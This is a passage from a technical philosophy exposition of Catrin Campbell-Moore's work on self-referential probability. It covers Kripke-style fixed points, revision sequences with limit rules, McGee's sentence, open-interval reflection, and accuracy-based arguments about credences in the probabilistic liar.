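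The other argument comes from the philosopher Johannes Stern, who used the same strategy for principles about necessity. Asserting a sentence differs from mentioning it in quotation marks, and on a deflationist view, the purpose of a truth predicate, T, is to let us move between the two. Stern recommends making such moves only by using the truth predicate. The original introspection principle makes one without T, since it goes from asserting "P('φ') ≥ r" to giving the quoted sentence probability 1.

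The truth predicate is not strictly necessary here, however. Campbell-Moore notes that introspection is also consistent if the second clause begins "if the probability of φ is less than r". That condition also fails for π, and there is no contradiction because "less than r" is not equivalent to "not at least r". Campbell-Moore still prefers the version with T because it also works with other theories of truth.

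Open-interval reflection, by contrast, applies to every sentence, including π, but in the urn example it would make the agent certain only that her probability for B lies in intervals such as 0.4999 to 0.5001. Campbell-Moore's agent is certain that this probability is 1/2, but the restated principle gives her no information about π. She also avoids the mistake about ε, the sentence equivalent to "P('ε') < 1", because ε stays unevaluated in the least fixed point and so she is not certain that her probability for it is less than 1.

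### N-additivity and the need for ranges

For ranges, N-additivity applies to both ends. The lower end for "some number has F" must be the limit, as n grows, of the lower ends for "0 has F, or 1 has F, ..., or n has F", and likewise for the upper ends. Campbell-Moore proves that this holds at every fixed point if the measures m_w are countably additive, meaning that the weights of any infinite sequence of non-overlapping sets add up to the weight of their union. The procedure accepts "some number has F" at exactly those worlds where it accepts "n has F" for some ordinary number n. As n grows, the set of worlds where it accepts the finite disjunction grows towards this full set, and countable additivity ensures that its weight approaches the full set's weight.

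In such structures, some sentences must lack exact probabilities. The thesis derives this from a theorem of the philosopher Vann McGee. The derivation uses the series of claims "γ is certain", "it is certain that γ is certain" and so on, where γ is equivalent to the statement that some claim in this series is false. It assumes, for contradiction, that every sentence has an exact probability, given by the obvious rule.

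1. Suppose γ is false at some world. Then every claim in the series is true there, so the agent is certain of each one. By N-additivity she is certain of all of them together, which amounts to being certain that γ is false. But the first claim in the series is that she is certain of γ, so this is impossible.
2. So γ is true at every world. The agent is then certain of γ at every world, certain that she is certain, and so on. No claim in the series is false, so γ is false, which is a contradiction.

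The result covers every structure with finitely many worlds, including the urn. It leaves open whether some structure whose measures are only finitely additive could give every sentence an exact value.

### Axioms

Campbell-Moore also gives a set of axioms, ProbKFC, for reasoning about these models without constructing them. It adds axioms for probability to KF, a standard axiom system for Kripke's theory of truth, and the C stands for an axiom that no sentence is both true and false. Two axioms link truth and probability by making "P('φ') ≥ r" true exactly when P('φ') ≥ r, and its negation true exactly when P('φ') < r. Another axiom requires the lower ends of the ranges for φ and ψ to have the same sum as those for "φ and ψ" and "φ or ψ". A further rule makes ψ at least as probable as φ if the system proves "if φ is true, then ψ is true".

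Every closed-off model built from a consistent fixed point satisfies these axioms. Campbell-Moore needs the ω-rule to show the converse, that the axioms prove every sentence true in all such models. This rule lets us conclude that every number has F from the infinitely many premises "0 has F", "1 has F" and so on. With it, the axioms prove every arithmetical sentence that is true of the ordinary numbers. The rule doesn't exclude all models with extra numbers, because some satisfy exactly the same sentences as models without them. Nobody can write out a proof with infinitely many premises, so this completeness result doesn't provide a method for finding all the axioms' consequences.

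### The price in logic, and a version with sets of probabilities

Under the strong Kleene rules, "λ or not λ" stays unevaluated because both parts are unevaluated. Its probability therefore ranges from 0 to 1, although it is a logical truth. The contradiction "λ and not λ" has the same range. The closed-off model still satisfies "λ or not λ", so it follows classical logic even though the agent it describes does not.

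The lower and upper ends of the ranges obey versions of the probability axioms suited to non-classical logics, not the classical axioms. This qualifies Campbell-Moore's claim that introspection and the probability axioms are compatible once introspection is expressed with a truth predicate. The construction also lacks conditional probabilities, and Campbell-Moore doubts that the strong Kleene rules allow a good definition of them.

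Campbell-Moore's thesis tries a different approach based on supervaluation, which means considering many complete ways of filling the gaps and finding what they have in common. Each of these candidates gives every sentence an exact number at every world. Revising a candidate means interpreting P by its numbers, finding the worlds where each sentence is then true, and using the total weight of those worlds as the sentence's new number. A set of candidates is stable if revising all its members yields the same set.

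In the single-world structure, if a candidate gives π a probability below 1/2, then π is true and the revised probability is 1. Otherwise, π is false and the revised probability is 0. The stable set of values for π is therefore {0, 1}, with each value leading to the other. Every member of a stable set satisfies the classical axioms, so they all give "λ or not λ" probability 1.

Some philosophers already represent an agent's beliefs by a set of probability functions, called an imprecise probability. One reason is that her evidence may be too vague to support a single number. Campbell-Moore offers self-reference as a new reason. Many advocates of imprecise probability want the set to include every average of its members. She does not, because revising a candidate's value for π never gives an average such as 0.3. Jack Spencer raised a harder problem, which the thesis leaves open. If the whole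 set is the agent's state of mind, an introspective agent should be able to recognise that set, and the conflict with introspection returns.

The sentence γ causes a more serious problem. The thesis infers that stable sets exist from the fact that a larger set has a larger revision, but this allows a stable set to be empty, and in a single-world structure γ forces it to be. If a stable set had a member, that member would be the revision of a second member, which would be the revision of a third, and so on without end. Each candidate in this chain is certain of a sentence exactly when the next one makes the sentence true, so it makes γ true exactly when some later one makes γ false. If one candidate made γ false, all later ones would make it true, but the first of those would need a still later one that makes γ false. So every candidate makes γ true, which is impossible because none makes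 it false.

So the set {0, 1} is stable for π alone, but no non-empty set is stable for the whole language. A more common form of supervaluation, which the thesis mentions but does not adopt, avoids this problem. It uses all complete and consistent extensions of the verdicts reached so far, and these need not be revisions of one another. Under this form, "λ or not λ" still gets probability 1.

### Are too many sentences undefined?

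Christiano and his co-authors found Kripke's approach to truth "somewhat unsatisfying". In a passage from their 2013 draft, reprinted in MIRI's announcement, they object that the language has no predicate to test whether a sentence is undefined and that nothing limits how many sentences are undefined. They add that many properties that matter to anyone interested in self-reference become undefined, not just the pathological examples.

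In Campbell-Moore's account, only "problematic" sentences get ranges. A sentence is grounded if its evaluation ends in ordinary facts, and grounded sentences keep an exact value. These include existential claims about beliefs. One example, such as Chris's belief about a coin, is enough for the procedure to accept that he has some non-extremal degree of belief. Smith's remark that he doesn't have high credence in anything the next Prime Minister says that day can be grounded even if he wins and the remark therefore applies to itself. If he also said that day that Paris is in France, and he is confident of that, the procedure rejects the remark.

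The objection does hold for general laws, which an agent reasoning about her own reliability would want. A single liar sentence is enough to make a law about all sentences fail. For example, the claim that all tautologies have probability 1 has "λ or not λ" as an instance, so the procedure never accepts it, and it is false in the closed-off model.

The complaint about testing for undefined sentences only partly applies to Campbell-Moore's version. ProbKFC proves that neither λ nor its negation is true, so someone reasoning with the axioms can identify λ as undefined. But the statement that λ is undefined is itself unevaluated, and the agent in the model gives it the full range from 0 to 1. The approach in the order-theoretic abstract does not close off, so the agent's logic and the model's logic stay the same, but it loses the classical statement that λ is undefined.

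## What happens if probabilities are revised stage by stage?

Campbell-Moore's second approach gives every sentence, including π, a single classical probability, but lets that probability change from stage to stage. It extends the revision theory of truth, which Anil Gupta and Hans Herzberger developed independently and which Gupta and Nuel Belnap set out in a 1993 book. They treat "T('φ') if and only if φ" as a circular definition of truth and use it to improve on a first guess. Suppose we guess at stage 0 that no sentence is true. "0 = 0" still holds at stage 0, so we count it as true from stage 1 on. The liar λ, which is equivalent to "not T('λ')", also holds at stage 0, so we count it as true at stage 1. It then fails at stage 1, so we count it as not true at stage 2, where it holds again, and so on without ever settling.

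### Counting how often a sentence has held

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb added probability to the finite stages. The probability of φ at stage n is the proportion of the earlier stages, from 0 to n − 1, at which φ held. The liar holds at every even stage, so its probability is 1 at stage 1, 1/2 at stage 2 and 2/3 at stage 3.

Whether π holds depends on its own probability, so we have to compute its values one stage at a time. Let its probability be 0 at stage 0.

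1. At stage 0, the probability is below 1/2, so π holds. Its probability at stage 1 is therefore 1.
2. At stage 1, the probability is at least 1/2, so π fails. It has held once in two stages, which gives 1/2.
3. At stage 2, the probability is still at least 1/2, so π fails again. This gives 1/3.
4. At stage 3, the probability is below 1/2, so π holds. This gives 2/4.

| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
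|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of λ | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 1/2 | 4/7 |
| Probability of π | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 3/7 |

Both sequences tend to 1/2. Campbell-Moore (2019), in *Limits in the Revision Theory*, notes that for other thresholds r, the probability of a sentence equivalent to "my probability is not at least r" likewise tends to r. Open-interval reflection requires the same values.

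### What carries over to a limit stage

The finite stages are not enough. One claim, for example, is that "0 = 0" is true, that it is true that it is true, and so on for any number of steps. This claim fails at every finite stage, because only the first n steps have come out true at stage n. Revision therefore continues at a stage ω after all the finite stages, then at ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Stage ω is called a limit stage, and another limit stage follows each further endless run. A limit stage has no immediate predecessor to revise, so it needs its own rule.

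Under Gupta and Belnap's rule, a sentence whose truth value has settled before the limit keeps that value at the limit. This is too weak for probabilities, which can converge without settling. For example, the probability of T('0 = 0') runs through 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. It never stops changing, so the rule would allow any value at ω, although only 1 makes sense.

Campbell-Moore instead carries over every closed property that has settled. A property is closed if, whenever a sequence of interpretations with the property converges to another interpretation, that one has it too. "The probability of φ is at most 1/2" is closed, and so is "the probabilities of φ and ψ add up to 1". "The probability of φ is below 1/2" is not closed, because numbers below 1/2 can converge to 1/2.

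T('0 = 0') shows why the rule has to leave out strict inequalities. Its probability is below 1 at every finite stage but eventually stays above 0.9, above 0.99 and above every other number less than 1. If all these properties carried over, the probability at ω would have to be below 1 and also at least as large as every number below 1, which is impossible for a real number.

When the properties are closed, some interpretation always meets the rule. Any finite number of settled properties hold together at some late enough stage. Because the space of interpretations is compact, closed properties can all hold at once if every finite group of them can. Christiano et al. relied on compactness in the same kind of space.

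Compactness does not make the choice unique. Campbell-Moore's example is a sentence δ equivalent to

P('δ') < 0.4, or (0.4 ≤ P('δ') ≤ 0.6 and T('δ')).

δ works like a thermostat. When its probability falls below 0.4, δ starts to hold, and the probability rises. Between 0.4 and 0.6, T('δ') keeps δ doing whatever it did at the stage before, so it goes on holding until the probability passes 0.6. It then fails until the probability is below 0.4 again. Each new stage changes the proportion by less than the last, so the swings take longer and longer, but they never get smaller. The rule requires only that the probability of δ at ω lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Campbell-Moore proves that every limit stage leaves infinitely many choices, and her existence proof gives no method for making one. She therefore regards the rule as a test of whether a given series counts as a revision sequence, not as a recipe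 for building one.

After a limit stage, the count starts again. At ω + 1, the only stage counted is ω, so every sentence has probability 0 or 1, and the probability of λ has to approach 1/2 again. To keep these restarts from affecting later limits, Campbell-Moore, in her thesis, ignores a finite number of stages after each limit when deciding whether a property has settled. In joint work, Campbell-Moore and colleagues instead look for probability functions that track how often a sentence holds across a whole transfinite revision sequence, a problem that Leitgeb had left open.

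### Coherence, truth and McGee's sentence

The probabilities at every limit stage are coherent. Proportions obey the probability axioms, so coherence holds at all the stages after stage 0, and because coherence is a closed property, it carries over to the limit stages.

Limit stages also satisfy what Leitgeb calls Probabilistic Convention T: P(φ) = P(T('φ')) for every sentence φ. This is possible even though Tarski showed that φ and T('φ') cannot always have the same truth value. T('φ') holds at a stage exactly when φ held at the stage before. Its sequence of truth values is therefore that of φ shifted by one stage, so after n stages the proportions of stages at which the two sentences held differ by at most 1/n. At the limit the difference is 0.

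Campbell-Moore also derives a restricted form of self-trust. If the agent gives positive probability to "P('φ') = 1", then she is certain of T('φ') conditional on it. This holds because φ can have probability 1 at a finite stage after stage 0 only if it held at every earlier stage, including the one immediately before. Replacing T('φ') with φ in this principle leads to a contradiction.

N-additivity fails. The counterexample is again McGee's sentence γ, now about truth instead of certainty. It is equivalent to the claim that T('γ'), T('T('γ')'), and so on are not all true. The starting guess is again that no sentence is true.

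1. At stage 0, T('γ') fails, so γ holds.
2. At stage 1, T('γ') holds, but the second claim in the series fails, so γ holds again.
3. In general, at stage n the first n claims hold and the next one fails, so γ holds at every finite stage.

The frequency of γ is therefore always 1, and the frequency of each claim in the series tends to 1. So at ω the agent is certain of each claim and certain that at least one of them is false. At each finite stage after stage 0, the probabilities are N-additive, because they average finitely many models that contain only the ordinary numbers. N-additivity is not a closed property, and it fails at ω.

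Cieśliński and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by adding N-additivity to their minimal axioms. The stronger set is consistent but ω-inconsistent, meaning that for some property F, it proves that 0 has F, 1 has F, and so on, but also that not every number has F. They consider this "almost as bad as full inconsistency", so they reject the stronger set as a background for studying rational belief.

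They accept the weaker, finitely additive set of axioms. They use a revision sequence to show that its theorems can all be true of the ordinary numbers. They collect the sentences that hold from some finite stage on, extend this collection to a complete and consistent set, and give its members probability 1 and all other sentences probability 0. The weaker axioms also prove no new mathematical theorems.

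Even these axioms allow only limited self-trust. Under them, each theorem has probability 1, but no consistent extension of the axioms can prove the general claim that all its theorems have probability 1. Such an extension would prove that "0 = 1" has probability 1 if it is provable. Since it also proves that "0 = 1" has probability 0, it would prove that "0 = 1" is unprovable. That would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

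Van Fraassen's reflection principle, on which an agent defers to her later probabilities, also causes trouble. Suppose an agent obeys it and her probabilities will in fact stay the same. Cieśliński and colleagues prove that she cannot be certain they will. This would be an odd requirement for someone who knows that no new evidence will arrive.

### Does open-interval reflection hold at the limit?

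Campbell-Moore does not compare her limit stages with Christiano et al.'s reflection principle, but a short calculation shows that the first one, ω, satisfies it for every sentence whose frequency converges, including λ and π. Suppose the frequency of φ converges to a number v strictly between a and b. Then "a < P('φ') < b" holds at all but finitely many finite stages, so its own frequency tends to 1. At ω, φ therefore has probability v and "a < P('φ') < b" has probability 1, as reflection requires.

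The calculation also illustrates the infinitesimal error about ε, the sentence equivalent to "P('ε') < 1". If its probability starts at 0, then ε holds at every finite stage except stage 1, so its probability at stage n is (n − 1)/n. The shortfall from 1 is 1/n, which is positive at all these stages but tends to 0, and this produces the agent's error at ω.

Reflection fails for δ because its frequency does not converge. The rule allows δ to have probability 1/2 at ω, and reflection would then require certainty that 0.45 < P('δ') < 0.55. But the frequency of δ keeps leaving this interval. To find how often the frequency is inside it, suppose a rise begins at some large stage N, when the probability is about 0.4.

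- The probability reaches 0.6 at about stage 1.5N and returns to 0.4 at about stage 2.25N, where the next cycle starts.
- On the way up, it is between 0.45 and 0.55 from about stage 1.09N to stage 1.33N.
- On the way down, it is in that interval from about stage 1.64N to stage 2N.

Over all the earlier cycles, the proportion of stages inside the interval swings between 4/9 and 6/11. At ω, the probability of "0.45 < P('δ') < 0.55" is therefore in that range, far from 1. Choosing another value for δ would not help, because δ's frequency is also outside any sufficiently narrow interval around that value for a substantial share of the stages.

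The 2013 theorem is stronger in this respect because its fixed point satisfies reflection for every sentence at once. A revision sequence only gives the probabilities that repeated revision produces, and for δ these don't settle on a particular value.

### From frequencies to beliefs

These probabilities measure how often a sentence holds as we revise our interpretation of "true" and "probability", not how confident anyone is in it. How a coin lands is an ordinary fact that stays the same at every stage, so "the coin lands heads" has frequency 0 or 1. An agent who doesn't know how the coin landed might reasonably give it 1/2. Campbell-Moore suggests calling the frequencies "semantic probabilities", and notes that they also cannot represent several agents with different opinions.

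Campbell-Moore's variant for beliefs uses the possible worlds described earlier, where a measure m_w represents the agent's beliefs at world w. The new probability of φ at w is the weight that m_w assigns to the worlds where φ held at the previous stage. If m_w assigns weight 3/4 to the worlds where the coin lands heads, for every w, then heads has probability 3/4 at stage 1, and the agent is certain of this at stage 2.

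The restated form of introspection, with T in its condition, holds at the successor stages after the first if the agent always gives weight 1 to the worlds where she has the same measure. In this variant, T and P both depend on what held exactly one stage earlier. If T('P('φ') ≥ r') holds now, then "P('φ') ≥ r" held at the previous stage in all the worlds to which she gives weight, so she is now certain of it. The original principle compares her current probability with what held one stage earlier, and these differ for π.

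Without frequencies, however, nothing smooths out the alternation. In a structure with a single world, the probability of π alternates between 0 and 1. "The probability of π is 0 or 1" is a closed property that has settled, so it must also hold at ω. Open-interval reflection would require a probability of 1/2, so it fails. Probabilistic Convention T can fail too. The probabilities of λ and T('λ') alternate in opposite directions and always add up to 1, so at ω one of them is 0 and the other is 1.

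Campbell-Moore shows how to restore Convention T with a Banach limit, a generalised average that doesn't change when a sequence is shifted by one place. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … and its shifted copy therefore have the same average, and they add up to 1 at every place, so that average must be 1/2. λ, T('λ') and π then all have probability 1/2. But reflection still fails, because "0.4 < P('π') < 0.6" is true at no finite stage and so has probability 0. The agent is 50% confident of π but certain that her confidence is not between 40% and 60%. Campbell-Moore finds Convention T attractive but prefers the closed-properties rule, because it yields coherence without a separate requirement.

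### What should an agent believe about π?

The constructions so far interpret a language, but they do not settle which degrees of belief, or credences, a rational agent should have in a sentence whose truth depends on those credences. A standard argument for coherence is that if an agent's credences are incoherent, some other credences are more accurate, meaning closer to the truth, however the world turns out. Caie argues that this comparison is mistaken for π because the agent's credences help determine how the world turns out. In his view, the agent should instead compare how accurate each set of credences would be if she had it.

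If we consider only π and its negation, inaccuracy is the average squared distance between their probabilities and their truth values, where true counts as 1 and false as 0.

- If she gives π at least 1/2, then π is false. The best she can do is to give π exactly 1/2 and not-π 1, for an average error of 1/8.
- If she gives π less than 1/2, then π is true. She can get close to 1/8 by giving π almost 1/2 and not-π 0, but cannot reach it.

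The best credences are therefore 1/2 and 1, which add up to 1.5. The coherent pair, 1/2 and 1/2, has an average error of 1/4, twice that of the best pair. Caie concludes that rationality can require incoherence.

Campbell-Moore replies that the criterion requires far more than giving up coherence. Since credence 1/2 makes π false, the best credence in a logically equivalent sentence, such as "π or π", is 0. The agent would have to give different credences to two sentences she can easily see are equivalent. For a sentence equivalent to "my credence in this is above −1/4 and below 1/2", the best credence is −1/4, unless one forbids negative credences. The best credences also depend on how one measures error. For one sentence Campbell-Moore constructs, they are 0.6 in the sentence and 0.2 in its negation under squared error, but 0.5 and 0 under absolute error.

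The most damaging objection is that an agent who abandons coherence to minimize her error can still violate introspection. Caie's other argument against coherence was that it conflicts with introspection. Take a sentence σ equivalent to "P('σ') ≤ 1/2". If the agent's credence in σ is at most 1/2, σ is true and her error is smallest at 1/2. Any higher credence makes σ false and her error larger. So she should give σ exactly 1/2. Introspection then requires her to be certain that her credence in σ is at most 1/2. But σ is equivalent to that claim, and she gives σ only 1/2.

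Similarly, if the agent buys and sells bets at prices equal to her credences, a bookmaker can exploit her whatever her credence in π. With a credence of 0.7, she would pay 70p for a bet that pays £1 if π is true, and lose her money because π is false. With a credence of 0.3, she would sell the same bet for 30p and have to pay out £1, because π is true. Campbell-Moore answers that the agent should not bet at her credences here. If she knows that her credence is 0.3, she knows that π is true and should be willing to pay up to £1 for the bet.

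Her alternative for accuracy follows the philosophers Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein, who distinguish the accuracy of a state of belief from the results of adopting it. Credences should fit the world, and a credence is no better for having changed the world to fit it. The agent should therefore judge possible credences from the standpoint of her current ones. If her credence in π is 1/3 and she knows this, π is true, so the most accurate credence is 1. Once she adopts that credence, π is false and the most accurate credence is 0.

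This is the same sequence of 0s and 1s as in the single-world structure. Campbell-Moore proves that the connection holds generally for finite structures and finite sets of sentences that include every sentence whose probability they mention. For a large class of error measures, which includes squared error but not absolute error, the credences that look most accurate from the agent's current standpoint are exactly those of the next revision stage. But no credence in π looks best from its own standpoint, so an agent who follows this criterion never stops revising. With the ranges of the Kripke-style construction, she can stop at a fixed point, where her ranges look best to her by a suitably adapted measure.

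Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational agent should suspend judgment on the probabilistic liar. Bowen treats suspension as a definite attitude rather than the absence of one, and represents it by imprecise credences. This gives a principled reason to relax coherence and avoids the endless movement between 0 and 1. But a new paradox arises for a sentence that is true exactly if the agent suspends judgment on it or gives it a credence below 1/2. If she suspends judgment and knows that she does, she has conclusive reason to believe the sentence. Bowen accepts that such "revenge" problems arise and argues that a rational agent can respond to them with indeterminate attitudes, where there is no fact about which attitude she has.
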